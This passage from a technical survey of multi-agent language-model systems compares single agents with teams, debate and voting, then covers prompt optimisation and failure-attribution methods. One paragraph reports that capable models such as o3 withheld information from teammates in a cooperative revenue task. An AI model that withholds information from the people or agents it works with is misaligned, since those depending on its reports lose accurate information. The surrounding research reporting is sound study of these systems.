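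Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debate each of 250 exam questions for three rounds. The debaters got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 samples got 58.1% and used fewer tokens. Given the uncertainty in that difference, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better. The difference in unanimous errors was clearer. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement before it.

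### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to pipelines. If an agent reads a context C and passes a message M to the next agent, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), meaning that M can't contain more information about the answer Y than C does. In the investor team, for example, the calculator receives a list in which the purchase date is already wrong.

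They tested this with four models on questions that require combining several facts. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, and compared one agent with five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and a last agent writes the answer. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
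|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models barely reason, so the teams' lead there means little. The single agent leads from 500 tokens up, but debate almost catches up when the budget is large. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate stayed ahead of the ordinary single agent on the harder benchmark, though within the margin of error. The budget doesn't count tokens that agents read, which favours the teams. The budget is also only a ceiling, and the single agent often used much less.

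Tran and Kiela also looked at where the two systems disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed. But the team also drifted away from the question, and in 23 of its losses the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

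Even a useful pipeline may not need separate agents. For example, one model could write all of *MetaGPT*'s documents by playing each role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by running a team's pipeline in a single conversation. At each step, the software appends the next role's prompt and the same model continues. On seven benchmarks covering code, maths, question answering, shopping and travel planning, the single agent performed about as well as the team it replaced. The paper also introduces OneFlow, a method that searches for pipelines suited to this approach, with fewer agents and longer prompts.

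The replay can take less compute because a model can store its computations for text it has already read. Suppose the conversation is 1,000 tokens long at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 3,000 at the third. If a separate agent reads the whole conversation at each step, the agents process 6,000 tokens in total, while a single agent processes 3,000 because it processes each token only once.

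*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that the replay and the team produce the same distribution of transcripts if all the agents use the same model and see the same history, the tools behave predictably, and chance enters both systems in the same way. Many teams deliberately don't show every agent the same history. In a replay, the investor team's calculator would see the broker's records, and it might notice Ben's purchase date or be distracted by the extra text. A replay also runs one step at a time, so it can't speed up work that several agents could do at once. It also can't reproduce a team that mixes different models, although in one pilot test a single model matched such a team's score.

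### The same teams on different tasks

Question answering is a narrow test of teams, since many agents are meant to search, use software and react to what happens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks of this sort. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, kept prompts and tools the same, and matched the total compute. In the "independent" team, agents never communicate and the software joins their outputs together. The "centralised" team has an orchestrator, the "decentralised" one has agents that discuss as equals, and the "hybrid" combines the two. Five of the benchmarks gave these results:

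| Task | One agent's score | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, the independent team gained 2% and the centralised team lost 19%. The average over all teams and tasks was close to zero because very large gains and losses offset each other.

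The run records suggest why finance and Minecraft came out so differently. In finance, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the item. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that they needed for the task.

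Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: additional agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. It correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The number comes from a regression in which, leaving out a smaller term, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236s,

where s is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. However, the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below that.

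The structure of the task also seems to matter, separately from its difficulty. The command-line tasks were about as hard for one agent as the financial ones, but teams gained far less on them. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The rule gives developers a reason to measure the single agent first. If that agent already does well, a team can improve the results less and harm them more.

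### Where teams have done better

In June 2025, Anthropic described the team of agents behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the search, has subagents investigate different parts of the question at the same time, and combines what they find. The Decoder reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes an example that helped make him less sceptical of teams. The task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

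This comparison did not hold compute equal. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. ZenML reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The extra tokens could account for much of the gain, but a single agent may not be able to make good use of four times as many, because everything it reads has to fit in one context. A team is one way to get past that limit.

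Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026), is more cautious. According to AI Tech Publishing's summary, *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems*, teams used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as comparable single agents because they duplicated context, exchanged messages and summarised results for one another. Anthropic recommends a team only for constraints that one agent can't overcome, such as irrelevant material that fills the context, searches that can run in parallel, or more tools than one agent can choose between reliably. Parallel search mainly makes the result more thorough, and according to Blockchain News the total running time often increases.

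More recent experiments show gains from teams on very hard problems. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level maths problems. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). Lattimer and colleagues had noticed that agents that collaborate tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which they call an "idea basin". Their phased organisation explores alternatives first, then has a team check each promising answer.

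A difference of five problems could be luck, but a difference of ten is hard to explain that way. The baseline is also stronger than a single greedy answer, because independent agents get repeated attempts. Solve rates alone don't separate the effect of the organisation from that of the compute it used. In another of their experiments, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the gap was as large as 13 points.

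*Agensh* (2026) reports an experiment in which much larger groups of agents had six hours to reproduce complex software. Across five tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one task, reproducing the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% to 50.9%, and then to 55.1% with 1,024 agents. The comparison holds time equal but not tokens, so it suits a developer with a deadline and plenty of money. It doesn't show that 128 agents use a fixed budget better than one.

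Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly increase speed, and that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly. The pandoc figures fit the second point. The seven doublings from one agent to 128 added an average of 2.4 points each, while the three from 128 to 1,024 added 1.4 points each. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than one would like. The maths results from Lattimer and colleagues, which came out six weeks later, are some evidence against a strong version of the argument, because a better organisation let the same model solve problems that independent attempts did not. But they are stronger evidence for organising a few agents well than for adding thousands.

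Google (2026) reports that teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash also solved seven open problems in maths and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture. These results don't show how many of them one agent could have solved with the same budget.

### Tasks that suit a team

Teams help most consistently when the work divides into parts that need little coordination, such as looking up the boards of many companies. A developer can test for this by writing down what each agent would need from the others before it could start. If every agent needs the previous one's result, as in the Minecraft task, the agents can't work in parallel. If the parts turn out to affect one another, agents can interfere with each other's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

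Discussion can add information when the evidence is split among agents, but agents don't always share what they know. In a puzzle that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built, all five agents saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six clues that favoured the right one. Agents that debated chose the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, and agents that voted without discussion did so in 7.7%. Random guessing would have been right in 25%. Every agent mentioned both of its clues for the right candidate in only 6% of cases. A single agent with all the clues was right in 92.5% of cases and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604.

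The model in that test was small, but stronger models can also fail to share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a task in which agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped these models, and explicit communication rules helped the less competent ones. If privacy rules and context limits allow it, the simplest solution is to put all the evidence in one prompt. Otherwise, the message format should require each agent to report all its relevant information.

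A crowded context is a reason to have a separate agent do the reading. In an example from Anthropic's guidance, a customer support agent has to diagnose a technical fault with more than 2,000 tokens of order history in its context. A subagent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Tran and Kiela's experiments suggest that length alone doesn't justify this, and that their team helped more when the text was misleading or corrupted. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when they added irrelevant sentences to the context, but the team did clearly better when they replaced 70% of the words with random ones.

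The evidence on whether having many tools justifies a team is mixed. Anthropic recommends specialist agents when one agent would have 20 or more tools, but Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to be less efficient on tasks with many tools. But they kept the tools the same in every arrangement, so they may not have tested dividing the tools among specialists, as Anthropic recommends.

Checkable answers help because a check can stop a discussion from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In the model of debate above, a perfect check reduces b to zero, which raises the turning point a/(a + b) to 100%, so further rounds can only help. The proof checker Lean provided this kind of check for Google's proof of Knuth's conjecture, and automated tests can provide one for code. But a single agent can use the same check to choose among its own samples, and a fair comparison with a team has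 to allow this.

The current investor task has almost none of these features. Three short records fit easily into one prompt, every agent could see all of them, and the calculation can't start until the extraction is finished. One agent with a calculator would probably be enough. The three roles could be worthwhile if there were thousands of investors, records scattered across several brokers' systems, and a way to check each extracted purchase against its source.

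## Turning a failed run into advice for each agent

Suppose the investor team answers "Ben, on 16 March" and gets a score of 0. The developer learns only that something went wrong. The fault could be in any of the three prompts, in a tool or in the order of the agents. Agent symbolic learning, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the score with written comments and passes them backwards through the team, so that each agent gets its own advice. It was one of the first methods to change prompts, tools and pipeline in a single loop.

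### One round of agent symbolic learning

The method is modeled on neural network training. A network computes in layers, and training measures its error on an example with a number called the loss. The backpropagation algorithm then works from the last layer to the first, calculating a gradient for each weight that shows which way to change the weight and how strongly the loss responds. In agent symbolic learning, nodes take the place of layers, and prompts and tools take the place of weights.

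A round begins with an ordinary run, which the software stores in the run record τ. A language model then reads the record and writes an assessment, the language loss:

L = LLM(P_loss(τ)).

P_loss is a prompt template with a description of the task, the run record, a few worked examples, principles for judging and a format for the reply, which contains comments and a score. The developer can add the correct answer if there is one. Without it, the model has to judge the run from the task description, so a team can learn from tasks without known answers, provided the model judges well enough.

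Next comes the backward pass. Starting with the last node, a model writes advice for each node in turn, the language gradient:

g_n = LLM(P_grad(g_{n+1}, I_n, O_n, P_n, T_n, L)).

The last node has no successor, so its g_{n+1} is empty. For every other node, the model receives the advice for the node after it. In the published template, the model writes a suggestion for this node's prompt and a requirement for the output of the node before. The requirement connects one node's advice to the next. The template also includes an instruction to keep suggestions general, since the prompt will have to work on other data.

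Three optimisers turn the advice into edits:

- The prompt optimiser edits the task description, examples, principles and output format separately.
- The tool optimiser decides whether to improve a tool, delete it or write a new one, and then uses a prompt made for that operation.
- The pipeline optimiser adds, deletes or moves nodes.

Their prompts include a "learning rate", an instruction about how boldly to edit. If an edit is invalid, for example because it breaks the format of the pipeline file, the system tries again up to three times and then drops it. After a valid edit, the system reruns the example and restores the old team if the language loss is worse.

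Zhou and colleagues also describe a batched version. Several examples go through the run and the backward pass separately, and the optimiser reads all the advice for a node before editing anything. A batch that included a question about who placed an order first would give the optimiser evidence against writing "always use the purchase date".

### The wrong date, passed backwards

With the correct answer in the template, the language loss for the failed run might be: "Score 1 out of 10. The answer should be Ana, on 23 March. The team counted Ben's profit from 2 March, before he owned the shares." The backward pass could then produce the following advice, starting with the calculator:

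| Node | Advice for this node | Requirement for the node before | Edit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, calculator | The sums are right for the figures received, but nothing shows where the dates came from | Give the date on which each purchase went through, and label it | "If a date is not labelled as a purchase date, stop and report it." |
| 2, extractor | The records hold two dates, and the prompt does not say which one sets the price | The plan should define the price paid | "Take the price paid from the purchase date, not the order date." |
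| 1, planner | "What they paid" leaves the date open | None, as this is the first node | "Say which date each quantity in the plan refers to." |

The pipeline optimiser might also insert an agent that compares the extracted list with the records. The team would probably answer Ana on the rerun, and the system would keep the edits.

The advice each agent receives depends on the first assessment. If the language loss had been "Wrong name and date, check the calculation", the calculator would have received advice about its arithmetic, the extractor would have received a request for more precise prices, and the misreading would have remained.

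In the equations, the model could avoid this mistake because its input T_n includes what each tool returned, and therefore the broker's records with both dates. The templates in the paper's appendix contain less. The loss template has slots for the team's result and the expected answer, and the backward-pass template has slots for the prompt, the current output and the next node's requirement. A model given only these could not find out that Ben bought on 9 March. Anyone who builds such a loop should check that the run record reaches the model that writes the advice.

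### The results of 2024

Zhou and colleagues started from a hand-built team and compared it with the same team after learning:

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4 | 56.0% | 60.7% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | 23.8% | 38.8% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | GPT-4 | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Creative writing, out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
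| Five small games, out of 4 | – | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Both models are long out of date, so the gains from the loop matter more than the absolute scores. The gain on MATH with GPT-3.5 is large. The gain on HumanEval with GPT-4 is about one problem out of 164, and with GPT-3.5 the prompt-search framework DSPy beat the full method on HumanEval, scoring 66.7%. In the most informative baseline, a model improved each node's prompt separately, with no advice from later nodes. With GPT-4, this baseline scored 57.2% on MATH and 82.3% on HumanEval, 3.5 points below the full method on both. That difference combines the effects of the backward pass and the pipeline changes. The tool optimiser contributed little to it, because Zhou and colleagues switched tools off on these benchmarks.

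Scores for the games rose by more, but there were only five games. Two of them, a tank battle game and a version of 2048, each went from 2 to 4 and account for over half of the total improvement. GPT-4 marked the creative writing, and a team that learns from a model's comments may earn higher marks from models without writing any better. The changes themselves were sensible. For writing, the optimiser produced a pipeline that plans, drafts and revises, and for software, procedures like MetaGPT's. Zhou and colleagues also found that teams learned better when they started simple than when they started over-engineered.

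The rollback test is the weakest part of the design. The same judge writes the advice and decides whether it worked, so if its interpretation of the task is wrong, it will approve edits that fit that interpretation. The test also covers only the example that prompted the edit, and it undoes the edit only if the score drops, which is unlikely after a failed run because the score is already low. Suppose the extractor misreads the date half the time and the optimiser adds a useless sentence about tone. Half of the reruns will succeed anyway, and the edit will appear to have fixed the problem. The other half will fail with about the same score, so the useless sentence will usually stay then too.

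### How far the comparison with gradients goes

The analogy with backpropagation partly holds. The work goes from the last node to the first, the advice for one node takes account of the nodes that depend on it, and batches make the updates less erratic. But when a numerical gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it is guaranteed to lower the loss. No one can define a small enough step for a sentence, since a tiny edit such as deleting the word "not" can have a large effect. The chain rule, which backpropagation uses to work back from one layer to the previous one, is also exact, while a model writes the advice for each node and may get it wrong. If the advice for each node is sound 90% of the time when the advice passed back from the next node is sound, the first of ten nodes gets sound advice only about 35% of the time.

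Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, tried to bring the analogy closer to the mathematics. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient for a variable v adds up the contributions of every variable w that uses v directly:

∂l/∂v = Σ_w (∂l/∂w)(∂w/∂v).

The second factor depends on the other inputs to w as well as on v. TextGrad, a well-known method for editing prompts through written criticism, leaves those other inputs out. In the version of Wang and colleagues, a model writes each contribution with all the inputs in view, and a function Agg combines them:

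g_v = Agg{h_v(inputs of w, w, g_w) : w uses v}.

Suppose the calculator receives the planner's plan as well as the extractor's list. The advice for the planner then has to combine comments from two agents. The model also needs the plan to identify what is wrong with the list, because the extractor may have faithfully followed an ambiguous request. Wang and colleagues point out that agent symbolic learning handles only chains, where this problem doesn't come up.

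They tested the parts on a dataset of political statements, where a team of six prompts has to decide whether each statement is a lie. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard errors:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% ± 3.2 |
| No written feedback | 66.0% ± 2.8 |
| Feedback that ignores the other inputs | 63.2% ± 4.1 |
| No test before accepting an edit | 49.2% ± 5.0 |

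The first three versions are too close together to rank with confidence, but the last is clearly worse, at about chance level. In this experiment, the test that rejected bad edits therefore mattered far more than the advice that produced them.

A year later, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the analogy most directly in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They broke conditions that gradient training depends on and checked whether learning suffered. They optimised a single prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. When they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, accuracy on new questions did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. A network trained on wrong labels would have learned the wrong answers, but the prompts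 did not, even after a hundred updates on the same thirty questions. They did not overfit to the correct answers either.

Melcer and colleagues also replaced the chain of three requests (criticise the answer, criticise the prompt, rewrite the prompt) with a single request to rewrite the prompt. The chain did better on the logic puzzles when the system accepted every edit, but there was no significant difference elsewhere. Their explanation is that this kind of optimisation mostly finds general instructions, such as reasoning in steps or keeping within the length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

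One of their best prompts contains wrong advice that still raised the score. The right answer to some of the logic puzzles is "unknown", but models give that answer too often. A judging model mislabeled one such puzzle as having a definite solution. The feedback extended this error to all the puzzles, and the new prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy went up because "unknown" is usually wrong. The same instruction would do harm if the mix of puzzles changed.

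These experiments do not rule out the analogy. Melcer and colleagues used one model and one prompt, so they did not test whether advice remains useful after passing through several agents. Results also varied a lot between trials. Each comparison in which the system tested edits before accepting them had only five trials and about a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. Still, the evidence fits a more modest description of language gradients as a way to generate plausible edits that then need testing.

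### Finding the agent that caused the failure

Advice has to go to the agent that needs it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned failure attribution into a task with right answers. In its definition, a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. In the investor run, the decisive mistake is the extractor's, at step 2.

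Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs with a human verdict on each. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) counts 126 runs from teams that an algorithm had assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first verdicts. Even the verdict on the investor run is debatable. If the planner's vague "what they paid" counts as a mistake, the blame moves to step 1, because correcting that mistake would also have saved the run and it came earlier.

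Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the failed runs in three ways. It read the whole record at once, or judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that contained the mistake. Averaged over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
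| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right about half the time, and the best method for identifying the step was barely better than guessing. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. But the errors partly cancelled out over many runs. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer deciding which prompt to work on first can learn more from such totals than from the result for any single run.

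More training data was one response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produced labels automatically in two ways. For a failed run, a model that knows the right answer proposes a correction at each step in turn, the team continues from there, and the first correction that leads to success marks the decisive step. For a successful run, software corrupts one step, and if the run then fails, the location of the error is known. With more than 2,000 runs labelled like this, they trained a small model of 8 billion parameters to find the step. Its reward for a well-formed answer was

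½ exp(−(t̂ − t)²/2) + ½ [right agent],

where t̂ is the predicted step, t the true one, and the bracket is 1 or 0. A guess that is one step off still earns 0.61 of the credit for the step, which gives the model something to learn from near misses.

Without access to the correct answers, this model named the right agent in about 64% of Who&When runs. It found the right step in 37.3% of runs from algorithm-built teams and 20.7% of runs from Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, did about as well at finding the step, with 38.8% and 19.0%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then fed the small model's comments back to three existing teams over three rounds and report gains of 4.8 to 14.2%. These gains came from retrying with the comments, which did not become permanent edits.

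### Better figures, and what they measure

Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used which earlier results. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and where it went, before choosing the decisive step. In one example, a web agent correctly retrieves a table of films, but a second agent overlooks one film in it, and the team reports five matches instead of six. The map leads from the answer back to the second agent's comparison, and diagnosing the investor run requires the same kind of tracing.

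They compared this with seven other methods, on Who&When and on part of a newer benchmark called Who&When Pro. These are some of the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When, within 3 steps | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
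| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Even with a newer model, reading the whole record at once found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs. But it usually came within three steps, almost as often as DeFA did, and slightly more often with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much of DeFA's advantage is therefore in finding the exact step. This matters more when neighbouring steps belong to different agents, as they do in the investor team, than when one agent takes ten steps in a row.

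Every method does much better on Pro, probably because of how the benchmark was built. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Each failure therefore has exactly one cause, and the inserted error may stand out from the surrounding text. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution is nearly saturated on the benchmark's single-agent runs. Natural failures can have several causes or a disputed one, so the 52.7% figure is a more realistic guide for a developer with a failing team. For the same reason, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that collects several expert views of each failure, and questions how reliable fully automatic labels are.

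Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. Most of the failed agents had stopped too early or handed the customer to a human, without doing anything irreversible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). For the others, the decisive-step label goes by convention to the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

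A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time on their data, without using any of the text. They propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only a step's position. An accuracy of 80% means little without that comparison. By this measure, the methods they tested did no better than the position rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

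Some direct evidence suggests that better attribution leads to better edits. Deng and colleagues put DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a method that turns run records into reusable written instructions. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own diagnoses. The changes to the instructions are lasting, unlike the retries in the AgenTracer experiment.

### When the fault is in the task

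Everything so far assumes that a failed run means an agent did something wrong. Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), gives a reason to check that assumption. Hu studied agents that see each task only once and collect lessons in a growing "playbook". On Toolathlon, a hard and varied benchmark of tool use, the agents with playbooks did not consistently beat agents that learned nothing.

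To look for reasons, Hu built an automated procedure that compares run records with the benchmark's internal files, and used it to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 reports contained problems with the benchmark. 35 of them also contained a supported fault in the agent, and the other 39 found only the benchmark at fault. Broken tasks are likely to be overrepresented among tasks that agents often fail, so these numbers don't show how much of Toolathlon is defective. The audit also doesn't prove that these problems caused the disappointing results.

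A wrong answer key can still do serious harm when feedback is written. Suppose the person who wrote the key for the investor task mistakenly used the order date, making the expected answer "Ben, on 16 March". A team that read the records correctly would then fail. The language loss would identify Ben as missing, the backward pass would trace the "error" to the extractor, and the optimiser would instruct the extractor to use order dates. The team would get worse even if attribution worked perfectly at every step. Before acting on a recurring failure, it is worth having a person solve the task and compare the result with the key.

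Hu also tried giving the optimiser its own memory, so that it could learn across episodes to write better lessons. Neither of the two versions reliably beat the simpler method. With a smaller model, one version produced a much longer playbook and did worse.

### Scoring the outputs in between

Judging every agent's output can help when the final answer gives too little information about where a run went wrong, but developers usually have correct answers only for the end of the pipeline. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026), a tool from Sony, uses a model to work backwards from the correct final answer and write, for each node, the output that the next nodes would have needed. A second call compares this with the node's actual output and gives a score between 0 and 1. By default, the tool marks a node as passed at 0.8 or above and as failed below 0.55, and it shows the developer the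 marks and the reasons on a diagram of the team.

In the investor task, if Ana was first, on 23 March, then Ben's profit that day was below $600. With 60 shares at a price of $32, he must have paid more than $22 a share. The extractor reported $20, which must be wrong, and the developer can work this out without opening the broker's records. But the final answer isn't enough to work out the correct figure of $26. A model asked to write the expected output might well invent a price, so the developer should treat that output as a guess. PROTEA lets people edit it.

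In a document-inspection team with five nodes, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. In a recommendation team with six nodes, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five rose from 30% to 38%. People wrote and approved the prompt changes in both studies, and neither study tested how well the same people would do without the tool. They would probably have achieved some of the improvement just by paying attention to the prompts.

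Kawamura and colleagues also let the tool edit prompts by itself in five small teams that started with deliberately poor ones. Four teams improved, including a course-scheduling team whose score rose from 0.19 to 0.80. The test was easy because each team worked on a single query, and the results table favoured the edits by comparing the best score seen during editing with the average of three runs without edits. The fifth team, which solved word problems, stayed at zero. Its scoring gave almost nothing for a wrong final number, so the optimiser received about the same score for a nearly right attempt as for a hopeless one. Partial credit for intermediate facts, such as the right purchase dates, would help.

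### Waiting until a diagnosis recurs

Another remedy is to distrust any single diagnosis. *EMAS* (Fei, Si and colleagues, 2026) has the model that reads a run record fill in a form instead of writing free advice. The form gives the aim (accuracy or cost), the type of defect, the repair and the exact place. The repair can be to add, remove or split a step, add or remove a connection, or change a prompt. For the investor run, the form could give accuracy as the aim, a missing instruction as the defect, and a change to the extractor's prompt as the repair.

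Nothing happens to the team yet. The system keeps the entry and waits until enough different tasks have produced the same one, with a higher threshold for riskier operations such as removing a step. Only then does it build a changed team, and it runs the old and new versions on the same validation tasks. If C is the number of correct answers and T the number of tokens used, a change meant to improve accuracy has to satisfy

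C(new) > C(old),

and a change meant to save money has to satisfy

C(new) ≥ C(old) and T(new) < T(old).

The rollback test in agent symbolic learning relies on a judge's opinion of one example. This method instead counts correct answers across many examples, so it needs tasks with known answers.

Using Qwen3.6-27B, Fei and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn on Game24, a puzzle in which four numbers have to make 24. The full method reached 94.7%. When one diagnosis was enough to trigger a change, it reached 89.6% and used more than three times as many tokens per task. Without the validation test before a change is accepted, it reached 65.6%. As in the experiment with political statements, this test made the largest difference.

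Across four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 88.2% with this model and from 90.1% to 95.8% with the stronger Kimi-K2-6. These figures are too favourable because Fei and colleagues, as they acknowledge, used the test results to pick the best version of each team. A developer would not have those results when choosing a version.

They also report that 39 of 93 accepted changes lowered accuracy on the test set. The acceptance rule helps explain this, because it requires only one extra correct answer on the validation set. If a change has no real effect but flips ten validation answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong, it will show a net gain and pass 38% of the time. A larger validation set would let fewer such changes through, but each comparison would take more runs. Requiring a larger gain would also help, but it would reject some real improvements.

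## Rewriting the team's prompts

A test that rejects bad edits is only useful if some of the edits are good, and an optimiser can look for good ones in two ways. It can propose many prompts, score each one and build on the best, or it can read the records of a few runs, criticise the current prompt and rewrite it. The first method gets only one number per prompt. It might find that one version of the extractor's prompt succeeds on six investor tasks out of ten and another on seven, but those scores don't show that the purchase date is the problem. An optimiser that reads a failed run next to the broker's records could add a sentence that fixes this after one failure. It could also attribute the failure to the wrong agent and make a good prompt worse.

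### Searching by score

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is an early method of searching for better prompts by scoring them. At each step, a model receives a few example tasks and a list of earlier prompts, sorted from worst to best, with the accuracy of each. The model writes up to eight new prompts, and the software scores them and adds them to the list for the next step.

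Google's PaLM 2-L answered 71.8% of GSM8K problems correctly with the instruction "Let's think step by step", but only 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant much the same. It reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", an instruction found by OPRO. Nobody could probably have ranked these three instructions just by reading them, which is a good reason to measure how well prompts perform.

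Measuring takes many runs, though. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) followed the original procedure for 100 steps and used 3.5% of GSM8K's training problems, or about 260, at each step. Even one new prompt per step would require about 26,000 answers. The optimiser also has to be a fairly strong model. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), smaller models have difficulty using a long history of attempts.

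*Promptbreeder* (2023) describes a search that evolves both task prompts and "mutation prompts", the instructions for rewriting them. Each member of the population typically has two task prompts and one mutation prompt. Because the mutation prompts also evolve, this is an early case of a system that changes part of its own improvement procedure f.

OPRO and Promptbreeder were designed for a single model answering questions. A team has several prompts but usually only one score, for the final answer. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) tests a version of OPRO that gives every agent's prompt the whole team's score. If the extractor's new prompt is good and the calculator's is bad, both get the same low score. Changing one agent's prompt at a time avoids this problem, but it is slow, and some changes only help together.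 For example, telling the calculator to reject unlabelled dates achieves nothing until the extractor starts to label them.

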